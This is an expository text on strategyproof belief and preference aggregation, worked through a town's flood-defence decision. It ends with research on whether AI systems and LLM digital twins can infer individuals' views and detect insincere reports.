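Chambers and colleagues also show that averaging with strategic reports gives the same result as parimutuel betting, the system that racetracks use. Everyone's bets go into a pool, and those who bet on the winner share it in proportion to their stakes. Suppose Ana and Chloe bet equal sums, and 60% of the pool is on the river. Chloe thinks the river is more likely than that, so she bets everything on it. Ana thinks the odds are right, so she is willing to put 20% on the river and 80% on the sea. They divide their bets in the same proportions as their reports, and the resulting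 odds match the group's belief.

With three states, strategic reporting can leave everyone worse off. Suppose the flood may come from the river, from heavy rain or from the sea. Ana gives these probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and Chloe gives them 0, 1/2 and 1/2. If both report honestly, the average is 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. But each knows the other will support spending on rain, so Ana reports 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and Chloe reports 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The group then spends a third of its budget on each threat, although both would have preferred the honest average.

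These results assume that people know one another's beliefs, while whoever runs the mechanism doesn't. Ana needs to know that Chloe will report 1 to choose 0.2. If Chloe honestly reported 0.8, Ana's 0.2 would bring the average down to 0.5, lower than Ana wants.

Researchers don't yet know whether any attractive strategyproof rule exists for this problem with three or more states. Chambers and colleagues prove that under any such rule, the group's belief must not change when people move their own beliefs towards it. Averaging doesn't meet this condition. In a group of two, if Ana moves from 0.6 to 0.7, the average rises from 0.7 to 0.75. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's beliefs, meets the condition when the number of people is odd, but this doesn't prove that it is strategyproof.

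### Medians of forecasts

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, assume that people want the group's estimate to move towards their own, without modelling a decision. Under this assumption, taking the ordinary median prevents people from manipulating any single estimate, but separate medians can contradict one another. For example, if three engineers each estimate the chance of a large flood, the chance that the levee fails in one, and the overall chance of failure, which is the product of the two, the median for the overall chance may not equal the product of the other two medians.

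| | Large flood | Levee fails in it | Overall failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second engineer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third engineer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The medians are inconsistent, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. The town could discard the last column and multiply the first two medians, but the first engineer would then have a reason to lie. If he claimed that the chance of a large flood is 0.2, the group's overall chance would fall from 0.25 to 0.1, which is his own estimate.

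Dietrich and List prove that this problem arises whenever three or more estimates constrain one another in a way that no two of them do alone. Any rule that accepts all consistent estimates, always produces consistent ones, treats all people alike and is neutral can then be manipulated in some cases. Neutral means that if one camp's estimates prevail over another's, that camp would still prevail if the two swapped estimates. This is awkward for anyone combining whole world models, which consist largely of estimates that constrain one another.

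Forecasts on an ordered scale are an exception. In *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, Laraki and Varloot (2021) ask each expert for probabilities over outcomes such as flood heights. For each threshold a, they look at Pᵢ(a), the *cumulative probability* that expert i assigns to the flood rising no higher than a.

A rule is *level-strategyproof* if, at every threshold, no expert can move the group's cumulative probability towards their own by misreporting. This protection holds even if nobody knows in advance which threshold will matter.

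Laraki and Varloot prove that a rule that treats all experts alike is level-strategyproof exactly when the group's cumulative probability G(a) has the form

G(a) = median(P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), f₀(a), …, fₙ(a))

The functions f₀ to fₙ are fixed in advance. None may fall as the threshold rises, each must be at least as high as the one before, and they must meet technical conditions that make G a valid cumulative probability. If the group must also adopt any forecast that everyone shares, f₀ is always 0 and fₙ is always 1. The proof shows that the group's number at a threshold can depend only on the experts' numbers at that threshold, so each threshold is a separate problem of the kind Moulin solved.

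The simplest such rule takes the experts' median at each threshold:

| Chance that the flood rises no higher than | 4 metres | 5 metres | 6 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second expert | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Third expert | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The group therefore gives a flood of up to 4 metres a chance of 0.2, one between 4 and 5 metres 0.4, one between 5 and 6 metres 0.3, and a higher one 0.1. These add up to 1. If the town had taken the median for each of these ranges, it would have got 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8. Cumulative probabilities avoid this problem because they only have to rise with the threshold. If they are inconsistent, some pair of them must be inconsistent, so Dietrich and List's theorem doesn't apply.

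The simple median can ignore a minority completely. If two experts are certain of a 4-metre flood and the third is certain of a 6-metre one, the group forecast gives 4 metres a probability of 1. Laraki and Varloot's *proportional-cumulative* rule would give 4 metres a probability of 2/3 and 6 metres a probability of 1/3. When all the experts count equally, its added values are 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, the same spacing that strategic averaging produced above. However, the rule can assign zero probability to a range that every expert considers possible.

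Level-strategyproof rules make honesty a best choice for experts who want the group's cumulative probabilities to be as close as possible to their own. The result holds for many ways of measuring that distance, including ones that give some thresholds more weight than others. But Ana wants something else. She believes the levee has a 0.8 chance of holding and wants the town to believe the chance is less than 0.3. Using the median only limits how far she can move the result. If the other two residents say 0.7 and 0.9, her claim of 0 lowers the average from 0.8 to 0.53, but it lowers the median only to 0.7. Rules that must resist lies about values as well as beliefs are far more restricted.

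### Paying for accurate beliefs

Laraki and Varloot avoid payments because some events are too distant or too catastrophic for anyone to settle up afterwards. When payment is possible, a *proper scoring rule* pays forecasters so that they expect to do best by reporting what they believe. *Strictly* proper rules make every other report worse. A common example is the Brier score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reviews along with several others. It charges the forecaster

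(r − y)²

where r is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the town builds the levee whatever Ana says, and she thinks it has a 0.8 chance of holding for twenty years. If she reports r, her expected penalty is 0.8(1 − r)² + 0.2r², which equals 0.16 + (r − 0.8)². That is 0.16 if she honestly reports 0.8 and 0.41 if she reports 0.3.

This works only if money is worth the same to her whether or not the levee holds. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) shows that an expert's other stakes in an event can affect the probabilities they state. If money would be worth twice as much to Ana after the levee failed, her best report would be 0.67, even if she didn't want to influence anyone.

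Betting markets depend on the same assumption. *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) treats the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if an event happens as the group's probability for that event. Traders risk their own money, so they have a reason to act on their true beliefs, but the model assumes that a dollar is worth the same to them in every state.

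### Forecasters who care about the decision

Ana's forecast also affects which action the town chooses. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) illustrates the problem with the example of a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

Suppose the mayor chooses the hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 0.5, and charges the forecaster €100 times the Brier score. The forecaster believes the chance is 0.4. Reporting 0.5 would cost her only €1 more on average, so if the hall's owner pays her €20 for the booking, she lies. Under a proper scoring rule, a small lie adds very little to the expected penalty, and it is enough to change the decision when the true belief is close to the threshold.

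Boutilier's solution is to deduct from the forecaster's payment whatever she gains from the decision. If the mayor charges her another €20 whenever the ceremony is in the hall, she no longer cares where it takes place, and honesty is again in her interest. Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the forecaster's own benefit from the chosen action. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how the mayor will decide.

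The mayor needs to know how much the forecaster benefits from each venue, but a rough estimate is enough to limit her misreporting. If the mayor knows her benefit from each venue to within €4 and always deducts the middle of the range, she can gain at most €4 by changing the venue. Moving her forecast by more than 0.2 would cost her more than €4. If the mayor charged €10,000 times the Brier score instead of €100, the limit on how far she would move her forecast would fall to 0.02. She would also lie only when her belief was close to the mayor's cut-off, where choosing the wrong venue does the mayor little harm.

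To deduct Ana's gain from the dam, the town has to know how much she values each result, which is the information the mechanism is trying to collect. If the town asked her, she could claim not to care which structure it built, and the town would deduct nothing. Prediction markets have a similar weakness. Chen, Gao and colleagues point out in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* that a trader with an interest in a decision may push the market's forecast in the direction that favours that interest.

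### Actions that nobody tries

If Ana's claim of 0.2 persuades the town to build the dam instead of the levee, nobody can find out whether the levee would have held, so Ana is never penalised for her lie. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) summarises the research on this problem. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision maker always picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the actions alike can reliably reward honest forecasts.

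The usual remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen. The town might build the levee with a 1% chance even if the dam looks better. It would then have to multiply Ana's penalty by 100 whenever it built the levee, or she could lower her expected penalty just by making the levee less likely. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that the decision maker sometimes has to take an action that looks inferior. A website might accept this when it tests two layouts, but a town is unlikely to relocate because of a random draw. The paper proposes scoring forecasts of something observable that doesn't depend on the choice instead. For example, Ana could forecast the result of a soil test at the levee site, which the town can carry out even if it builds the dam.

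Experts could instead recommend an action and forecast only its results. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that rewarding accuracy then gives bad advice an advantage. Relocation would certainly end the town's life on the river, so an expert who recommended it could forecast this perfectly and receive no penalty. An expert who recommended the levee would expect a penalty of 0.16. A payment that keeps the recommendation honest can strictly reward an honest estimate of how much the decision maker will value the result on average, but not honesty about the chance of any particular outcome.

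Oesterheld and Conitzer show that payment schemes of this kind amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project. That makes sense for a company, whose value everyone can measure in money. The town's project has a different value in each resident's world model, so the residents would first have to agree on what a share pays.

Competition between forecasters can also help. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) studies schemes in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss, and the decision maker takes the action that received the most attractive forecast from any forecaster. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action. Forecasters gain nothing by lying or by being honest about the other actions. This works only if the forecasters care about their scores and not about which action is chosen.

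### Hidden variables that nobody can check

Ben believes that a levee would wrong the river somewhat. Even if the town builds one, it will never be able to observe y and calculate his penalty.

*Peer prediction* replaces the missing fact with someone else's report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the original method, published by Miller and colleagues in 2005, which pays people according to how well their reports predict the report of a randomly chosen peer. Suppose Ben has a neighbour who shares his world model, and each of them privately senses either distress or calm in the river. The chance that one senses distress is 0.7 if the other senses distress and 0.3 if the other senses calm. The town can treat a report of "distress" as a forecast of 0.7 that the other will also say "distress", and a report of "calm" as a forecast of 0.3. It then charges each of them the Brier score for their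 forecast.

If Ben senses distress and his neighbour is honest, Ben expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting distress and 0.37 for saying "calm". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, although nobody ever observes the river's state. But if both always say "calm", each gets a penalty of only 0.09, so they would do better to ignore the river and agree on an answer.

The method also requires people to start from the same probabilities and to know how their observations are related. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) adds that existing schemes assume people value each extra point of score equally, much as VCG assumes about money. Ben's neighbour might meet these conditions, but Ana and Chloe don't believe that the river can feel anything. Their reports would be unrelated to what Ben senses, so a payment based on them would reward him for giving the same answer every time.

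## Voting rules that resist lies about both beliefs and values

A town can ask residents for their beliefs and values separately, without charging anyone, and give them no reason to lie about either. To do this, it has to vote on plans that depend on how some uncertain matter turns out, and everyone has to recognise the ways it could turn out.

Suppose the town will wait until after next spring's high water before it does anything. The three states are a peak in March, April or May, as measured by the river gauge. The three outcomes are the dam, the levee and relocation. An act is a plan that names one outcome for each state, such as building the dam after a March peak and relocating after a peak in April or May, so there are 27 possible plans. Each resident reports a probability for each month and a value for each outcome, and the town's rule picks a plan.

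The residents value the outcomes as before. Ana gives the dam, the levee and relocation 10, 8 and 0, Ben gives them 0, 6 and 10, and Chloe gives them 9, 10 and 0. They disagree about the month:

| | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Chloe | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each resident judges a plan by its expected value. If the town builds the dam after a March peak and relocates otherwise, Ana's expected value is 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 0 = 5.2. This assumes that the month of the peak doesn't change how much she values the dam. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, worked out which rules are strategyproof in this setting.

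### Why the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply

People with private ontologies may rank the three outcomes in any order, but not every ranking of the plans is possible. If Ana prefers the dam to the levee after a March peak, she also prefers it after an April peak, whatever the plan specifies for the other months. The theorem's fourth condition, that each person may submit any ranking of the options, therefore fails when the options are plans.

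Most rankings of plans cannot come from any set of probabilities and values. With two states and three outcomes, there are nine plans and 362,880 ways to rank them without ties. Bahel and Sprumont (2017) note in *Strategyproof Choice of Acts*, an earlier version of the work, that only 96 of these rankings can come from a set of probabilities and values. They assume throughout that nobody is indifferent between two plans, so nobody gives two different sets of months the same probability.

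### Dividing the months between people

A rule is unanimous if it picks a plan whenever everyone ranks that plan first. This is a weak condition. Ana's best plan is the dam in every month, so the condition applies only if all the residents have the same favourite outcome.

*Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (Panda and Pramanik, 2026) restates Bahel and Sprumont's theorem that, with at least three outcomes, a rule is unanimous and strategyproof exactly when it is a *locally bilateral top selection*. A top selection assigns each state to one person, and the plan's outcome in that state is that person's favourite. The assignment may depend on people's reported beliefs, but not on their reported values.

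"Locally bilateral" describes how the rule hands out the states. It first sorts them into fixed groups. Within each group, it uses one of three kinds of assignment:

- A *constant* assignment gives each state to a fixed person, whatever anyone reports.
- In a *bilaterally dictatorial* assignment, one person gets whichever set of states she finds most likely from a fixed menu. A second person, also fixed in advance, gets the rest.
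- A *bilaterally consensual* assignment splits the group into two parts and provisionally gives one part to each of two people. They swap if each thinks the other's part is more likely, and otherwise keep what they have.

No set on the menu may contain another, because the person choosing would never want the smaller one. Each state must be in at least one set but not in all of them, since otherwise the same person would always get it. Within a group, only the relative probabilities of its own states count.

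### Ana picks a month

Suppose the town uses a bilaterally dictatorial assignment for all three months. Ana gets the month she thinks is most likely, and Ben gets the other two. If both are honest, the town builds the dam after a March peak and relocates after an April or May peak. The table shows what Ana expects from being honest and from each lie she could tell.

| Ana's report | What the town does | Ana expects |
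|---|---|---|
| Honest | Dam after a March peak, relocation otherwise | 5.2 |
| April is likeliest | Dam after an April peak, relocation otherwise | 1.2 |
| May is likeliest | Dam after a May peak, relocation otherwise | 3.6 |
| The levee is her favourite | Levee after a March peak, relocation otherwise | 4.16 |
| Relocation is her favourite | Relocation in every case | 0 |

Combining two lies doesn't help her either. If she gets outcome x in a month of probability P, and Ben's favourite is y, she expects

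P × v(x) + (1 − P) × v(y)

She can't change y, and nothing is worth more to her than her favourite. So whatever Ben reports, she does best when x is her favourite and P is as large as possible, and an honest report achieves both.

Ben's beliefs have no effect under this rule, so he can't gain by lying about them. He can choose only what happens in April and May, which he gives a combined probability of 0.8. He gets 8 by naming relocation, 4.8 by naming the levee and 0 by naming the dam.

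A consensual assignment uses both people's beliefs. Say the town provisionally gives April and May to Ana and March to Ben. Ana thinks March is slightly likelier than the other two months together, and Ben thinks it is much less likely, so they swap. Ana's expected value rises from 4.8 to 5.2 and Ben's from 2 to 8. Lying about the months could only lead either of them to block a swap they wanted or agree to one they didn't.

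Bahel and Sprumont's 2017 paper shows that for any fixed division of the states between people, there is a consensual rule that everyone expects to be better for them. People expect these gains because they disagree about the month, just as Alice and Bob both expected to gain from betting on the colour of the cake.

People can only exchange states in which the same outcomes are available. If a May peak left too little time to build a dam before winter, for example, Ana and Ben couldn't trade May for March.

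### Why a trade can involve only two people

The town might try to include Chloe by giving each resident one month. Ana would get the month she found most likely, Chloe the next month and Ben the one after that, with March following May. But Ana could then gain by lying.

If she honestly says March is most likely, the plan is the dam in March, the levee in April and relocation in May, and she expects 5.2 + 0.96 + 0 = 6.16. If she claims May is most likely, the dam moves to May and the levee to March, and she expects 3.6 + 4.16 = 7.76. Bahel and Sprumont use an example with the same beliefs to show why this kind of rule fails.

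Ana likes the levee almost as much as the dam, so she cares about Chloe's month as well as her own. She might value the favourites of everyone in any group she belongs to, so a strategyproof rule must not let her raise, by lying, the probability that the group's months include the one that occurs. Bahel and Sprumont prove that under such a rule, the smallest possible change to someone's beliefs can at most make her exchange states with one other person. The rest of the theorem follows from this.

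### What the rules ignore and whom they favour

None of these rules takes account of how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. In the proofs for their published article, Bahel and Sprumont first show that only each person's ranking of the outcomes can matter, and then that only their favourite outcome can.

As a result, the rules can't choose a compromise that nobody ranks first. Suppose Ana and Ben were the only residents and both valued the levee at 9.9. Each would prefer the levee to a gamble with a less than 99% chance of their favourite outcome and their worst outcome otherwise. The rules still couldn't choose the levee for any month.

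More generally, only a dictatorial rule can be strategyproof and unanimous and never choose a plan that everyone would exchange for another. Some difficulties would remain even if everyone reported honestly. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that when people's beliefs differ, no group preference with the expected-utility form can respect all their unanimous preferences, as Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*.

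The rules also favour the people they name. When Ana picks a month, Chloe's report has no effect on the plan. If the menu offered pairs of months instead of single ones, Ana would pick March and May and expect 8.8 instead of 5.2. The town would therefore have to decide who gets which role and what is on the menu before anyone voted. With three months, at most three residents could influence the plan, even in a town of thousands.

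One advantage of the rules over VCG is that a group can't manipulate them. If several residents coordinate their lies, at least one of them fails to gain.

*Compromise and strategyproof social choice under uncertainty*, a master's thesis by Pianella (2020), looks for strategyproof rules that compromise, for two people, two states and three outcomes. The rules have to pick one particular outcome, say the levee, whenever both people rank it second and have different favourites. One such rule builds the levee unless both people prefer the dam. But this rule never picks relocation, even if both people rank it first, so it isn't unanimous. It also ignores how strongly people feel, so it would build the levee for Ana and Ben even if both valued it at only 0.1.

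### Treating all voters alike

A town that wants to count every ballot equally needs an *anonymous* rule, one that picks the same plan when residents exchange ballots. Bahel and Sprumont's theorem implies that no anonymous rule is both unanimous and strategyproof. Bahel (2024), in *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences*, therefore weakens unanimity.

The weaker condition, *range-unanimity*, covers only plans that give each state an outcome the rule can select for that state. If everyone has the same favourite among these plans, the rule must pick it. A rule that can never select relocation may satisfy this condition, even if everyone in a town wants to relocate.

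Bahel proves that an anonymous, strategyproof and range-unanimous rule can assign at most two outcomes to any one state. Suppose such a rule could assign any of the three outcomes to March. Residents who are almost certain that the river will peak in March care almost only about the plan's outcome for that month, so for them the rule works like an ordinary vote among three options. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof vote among three options has a dictator, so the rule can't be anonymous.

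Such a rule splits into separate parts, each for its own group of states. A part either names the same outcome whatever people report, or uses two outcomes fixed in advance. The pairs can differ, so the town might use the dam and relocation for March, and the dam and the levee for April and May. There are four kinds of part with two outcomes. Here is how each works if the outcomes are the dam and the levee:

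- A *simple* part names the dam for all its months if the number of residents who prefer the dam reaches a fixed quota, and the levee otherwise.
- A *quasi-dictatorial* part names the levee throughout if nobody prefers the dam, and the dam throughout if two or more people do. If exactly one person prefers the dam, she gets it in whichever set of months she finds likeliest from a menu of at least three.
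- A *dyadic* part splits its months into two sets. If support for the dam is neither very low nor very high, residents vote on which of the two sets gets the dam and which gets the levee.
- An *iso-filtering* part holds different votes for different levels of support. As more people come to prefer the dam, some months leave the vote and get the dam automatically.

The quasi-dictatorial part is anonymous because anyone can turn out to be the only supporter of the dam. It also heavily favors the dam, since two supporters in a town of a thousand would be enough to get it in every month.

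As an example of a dyadic part, let one set be March and the other April and May. The town builds the levee if none of the three residents prefers the dam to the levee, and it builds the dam if all three do. If one or two do, the residents vote by simple majority between two plans. Plan I is to build the dam after a March peak and the levee otherwise, and Plan II is the reverse.

Only Ana prefers the dam, so they vote. Each resident wants their preferred outcome in the set of months they find likelier:

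| | Prefers | Likelier | Expects from plan I | Expects from plan II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dam | March | 9.04 | 8.96 |
| Ben | Levee | April or May | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Chloe | Levee | March | 9.3 | 9.7 |

Plan I wins by two votes to one. Ana can't gain by claiming to prefer the levee, because the town would then build it for certain and she would get 8. If Ben or Chloe claimed to prefer the dam, the dam would have two supporters and the town would hold the same vote. A resident who votes for the plan they like less can only help it win.

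Everyone's vote between the plans must count equally here because the vote takes place at two different levels of support. If dam supporters' votes counted for more, someone who preferred the levee might pretend to support the dam to give their own vote more weight. When the vote takes place at only one level of support, such a false claim cancels the vote, so Bahel allows unequal weights in that case.

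An iso-filtering part for the same three residents could work as follows. With one supporter, the dam gets either March or April. It gets March if at least one person who prefers the levee finds April more likely than March, and otherwise it gets April. With two supporters, the rule removes March from the vote and assigns it to the dam. The dam also gets April if at least one of its supporters finds April more likely than May, and otherwise it gets May. With three supporters, the dam gets all three months.

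Bahel proves that a rule is anonymous, strategyproof and range-unanimous if and only if it is a combination of these four kinds of part, along with parts that never change. Which of these rules a group should choose is an open question. The rules use everyone's beliefs and treat all ballots alike, but someone still has to choose the pair of outcomes for each month.

A voting rule can satisfy both unanimity and anonymity without giving people a reason to lie if they ignore probabilities. Demeze-Jouatsa (2021), in *Ambiguous Social Choice Functions*, considers voters who compare plans by their worst outcomes, then by their second-worst if those are the same, and so on. The town could list the three residents' favourites alphabetically and assign them to the months in order, so the plan would be the dam for March, the levee for April and relocation for May. These voters have no reason to lie,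 because they care about which outcomes are possible, not how likely each one is. Voters who thought about the chances of each month might well have a reason.

### When honesty has to be obviously best

People may lie even under a strategyproof rule if they don't see that honesty is best. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard for procedures in which people answer questions in turn. Such a procedure is *obviously strategyproof* if, at the point where an honest answer and a lie first differ, the worst result that could follow the honest answer is at least as good as the best result that could follow the lie.

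Panda and Pramanik prove that dictatorships are the only unanimous rules for choosing plans that can meet this standard. Their proof starts from Bahel and Sprumont's theorem. Under any locally bilateral top selection, someone who gets a state for some set of reported beliefs gets at least one state for every set, so they only need to show that two people can't both get states.

Suppose Ana has March and Ben has April and May. The proof compares two cases:

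| | After a March peak | After an April or May peak |
|---|---|---|
| Ana names the dam, Ben names relocation | Dam | Relocation |
| Ana names the levee, Ben names the dam | Levee | Dam |

Ana's true favourite is the dam, but she expects 5.2 from the first plan and 0.52 × 8 + 0.48 × 10 = 8.96 from the second. If she is the first to answer differently in the two cases, honesty could lead to 5.2 and lying to 8.96. So honesty isn't obviously best for her.

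The other possibility is that Ben is the first to answer differently. Suppose he values the dam at 10, relocation at 9 and the levee at 0. An honest answer could lead to the second plan, which he expects to be worth 8, and a lie could lead to the first, which he expects to be worth 9.2. Honesty isn't obviously best for him either, so no order of questions solves the problem. Panda and Pramanik show that one can construct such values however the two people's states are divided.

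Ana wouldn't really gain by lying, because her lie doesn't make Ben name the dam. To see this, she has to compare her options while holding Ben's report fixed, and Li's standard is for people who may not reason this way. The standard is less restrictive in some other settings. For example, some versions of the median rule meet it when preferences are single-peaked. Panda and Pramanik's theorem also doesn't cover Bahel's anonymous rules that leave out an outcome, because those rules aren't unanimous.

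### Without a shared list of states

All these rules assign events that everyone can recognise. Ana may predict the month of the peak from snowmelt and Ben from the river's mood, but both can read the gauge. The town couldn't make building the dam depend on whether the river was in a calm mood, because Ana and Chloe don't believe that rivers have moods. If Ben alone announced the river's mood, he would in effect choose the outcome. The plan also couldn't depend on whether the levee would hold, because nobody can observe that before the town builds it.

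Beliefs about things like the levee's strength can affect a resident's report only through the values she reports. Ana's 0.8 chance that the levee holds is part of the 8 she gives the levee. Under the unanimous rules, that chance has no effect, because the dam is her favourite whether the chance is 0.8 or 0.1. Under Bahel's rules, it matters only if it changes which of two outcomes she prefers. The residents can exchange months because they disagree about the gauge, but they can't do the same over the levee's strength or the harm a dam would do to the river.

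*Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a group chooses a shortlist, possibly at random, and a later procedure picks the winner from it. Each voter has private beliefs about how likely each option is to win at that later stage, but the rule can't refer to the events those beliefs are about. Under this restriction, the only unanimous and strategyproof rules are random dictatorships, which always produce a shortlist of one.

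Even a shared list of months may not be enough. Pianella quotes Kenneth Arrow's definition of a state as a description so complete that anyone who knew it would know the consequences of every action. The month of the peak is a far less complete description, and people whose ontologies barely overlap can't write a complete one that all of them understand. The theorems still apply to the months if each resident's values for the outcomes are the same in every month. That condition may fail, because a private world model can connect the month to things nobody else recognises.

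Suppose Ben now names the month he thinks is most likely and gets relocation in that month, while Ana gets the dam in the other two. Ben believes that the river peaks in April only when it has already forgiven the town, so moving away after an April peak would be worth 6 to him instead of 10. He thinks April is most likely, but naming it would give him an expected value of only 0.45 × 6 = 2.7. Naming May would give him 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, so he has a reason to lie about which month he thinks is most likely. The other residents couldn't have foreseen this unless they knew what he thought an April peak meant.

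## Telling a strategic report from an unusual world model

To foresee lies like Ben's about the month, an AI could try to model each resident's view of the world by asking what they believe exists, how those things affect one another and which of them matter. It could then compare the report it predicts from each resident with their actual ballot. But a surprising ballot may mean that the resident lied or that the AI misunderstood them.

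### What scores alone leave open

Any three scores could come from some set of beliefs and values, so an AI that has only a resident's scores can't show that she lied. Similarly, Degan and Merlo (2007), in *Do Voters Vote Sincerely?*, show that the votes in a single election can't refute the hypothesis that everyone voted sincerely, however many candidates there are. Votes by the same people in several elections can refute it under some conditions. Suppose a resident votes for a 1-metre levee over a 4-metre one, and later for a 6-metre levee over a 4-metre one. If her preferences are single-peaked and haven't changed, at least one of those votes was insincere. But the AI would have to assume that they are single-peaked, and someone with an unusual world model might sincerely dislike the middle height most. Degan and Merlo found that sincere voting could explain nearly all the individual votes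 they examined in US national elections since the Second World War.

An AI could consider a limited list of world models and suspect a strategic report when none of them fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tests a similar idea on a robot arm that people guide by hand. The robot has a list of objectives a person might have, and it learns less from the person's guidance when even the best-fitting objective explains that guidance poorly. The paper notes that this method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong assumption about how people act on their objectives. In the town, Ben's ontology might be missing from the list, while Ana might break the assumption that people report honestly, and both would look like a poor fit. A longer list doesn't help, because a long enough list contains a sincere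 explanation for any report.

### Evidence beyond the scores

The AI could ask Ana for her reasons. Suppose she says she gave the levee 0 because the ground under its northern end is soft. If she is lying, she has invented a hidden variable and has to make it fit everything else she reports. If the dam would stand on the same ground, for example, she has to explain why she still scores it 10. But a sincere resident may do worse than a liar who has prepared. She may feel sure that levees fail without being able to say why, or give one reason on Monday and a different one on Friday.

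Related choices are harder to fake. If Ana claims the levee has a 0.2 chance of holding, she should also oppose a new school behind an older levee of the same design and want more flood insurance. If she is lying, she has to repeat the lie in both decisions, even if she wants the school. To notice a contradiction, the AI has to know which choices go together. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some of a person's values from others as well as from behaviour.

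Sincere people often contradict themselves, though. Twin-2K-500 is a dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions, some of which they answered twice. Figures in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) imply that people's first answers predicted their second ones with only about 82% accuracy. According to Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*, habit and tiredness also affect choices, and doctors prescribe differently as they tire during the day. One remedy it lists for training data is to give more weight to people who answer consistently. In the town, this could give a careful liar more weight than a tired but honest neighbour.

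The AI could also ask for predictions. Suppose ten older levees of the same design face a flood this winter. Someone who gives each a 0.8 chance of holding expects eight to hold, while someone who gives each 0.2 expects two. Ana must either predict two, and lose money if the town pays for accuracy, or predict eight and contradict her claim. But the engineer who misread the soil survey would also predict two, sincerely and just as wrongly. Predictions also can't test Ben's belief that a levee would wrong the river.

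Past conduct is hard to fake if it happened before anyone knew about the vote. If Ana bought an uninsured house behind a levee two years ago, she probably thought levees were safe then. To fake this, she would have had to plan her lie before she bought the house. But a sincere resident may have bought the same house because she couldn't afford another, or may have changed her mind since. Once people know that the AI uses their conduct as evidence, they can choose their conduct to influence it.

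### What language models can infer so far

Researchers have tested how well language models predict what a particular person would say. They call a model given a person's earlier answers a *digital twin*. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins built from interviews and surveys that predicted people's answers to a general social survey 86% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Twins given only people's demographics reached 74%. In economic games, the interview-based twins reached only 66%.

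Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and gave their twins the same questions. A twin that is one step off on a 7-point scale scores 0.833 for accuracy. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographics, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, so the twins were also poor at predicting which people would give higher answers than others.

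A newer study, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires. The predictions in many set-ups stayed close to what the model would expect of people in general. The paper warns that a low average error therefore doesn't show that a model has captured the individual.

Other studies test how well models spot lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 programs that classify texts as truthful or deceptive. The pooled accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and large language models did no better than older methods. Only about 12% of the research reports used statements that someone could fully check. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people detect lies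 poorly without help but reach around 70% accuracy with structured methods.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and opinions about friends. The opinions are the closest to the town's ballots, because only the speaker knows whether they are sincere. The models were right 54.6% of the time overall. Some versions could look up passages from research on one of seven theories of deception, but this didn't make them more accurate. The choice of theory mostly changed how suspicious the models were. They judged 88% of statements truthful under one theory and 32% under another.

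People can also fool a deception classifier by changing their wording. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), participants who rewrote statements to mislead the classifier made lies look truthful in 52.7% of attempts and truths look deceptive in 52.2%.

An AI could look at motives instead of wording. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models discount advice from people who stand to gain from giving it. In the first experiment, a model estimated how many more blue than yellow circles an image contained, then learned another player's answer. Models changed their estimates less when the other player had offered the answer as advice than when the models had seen it secretly.

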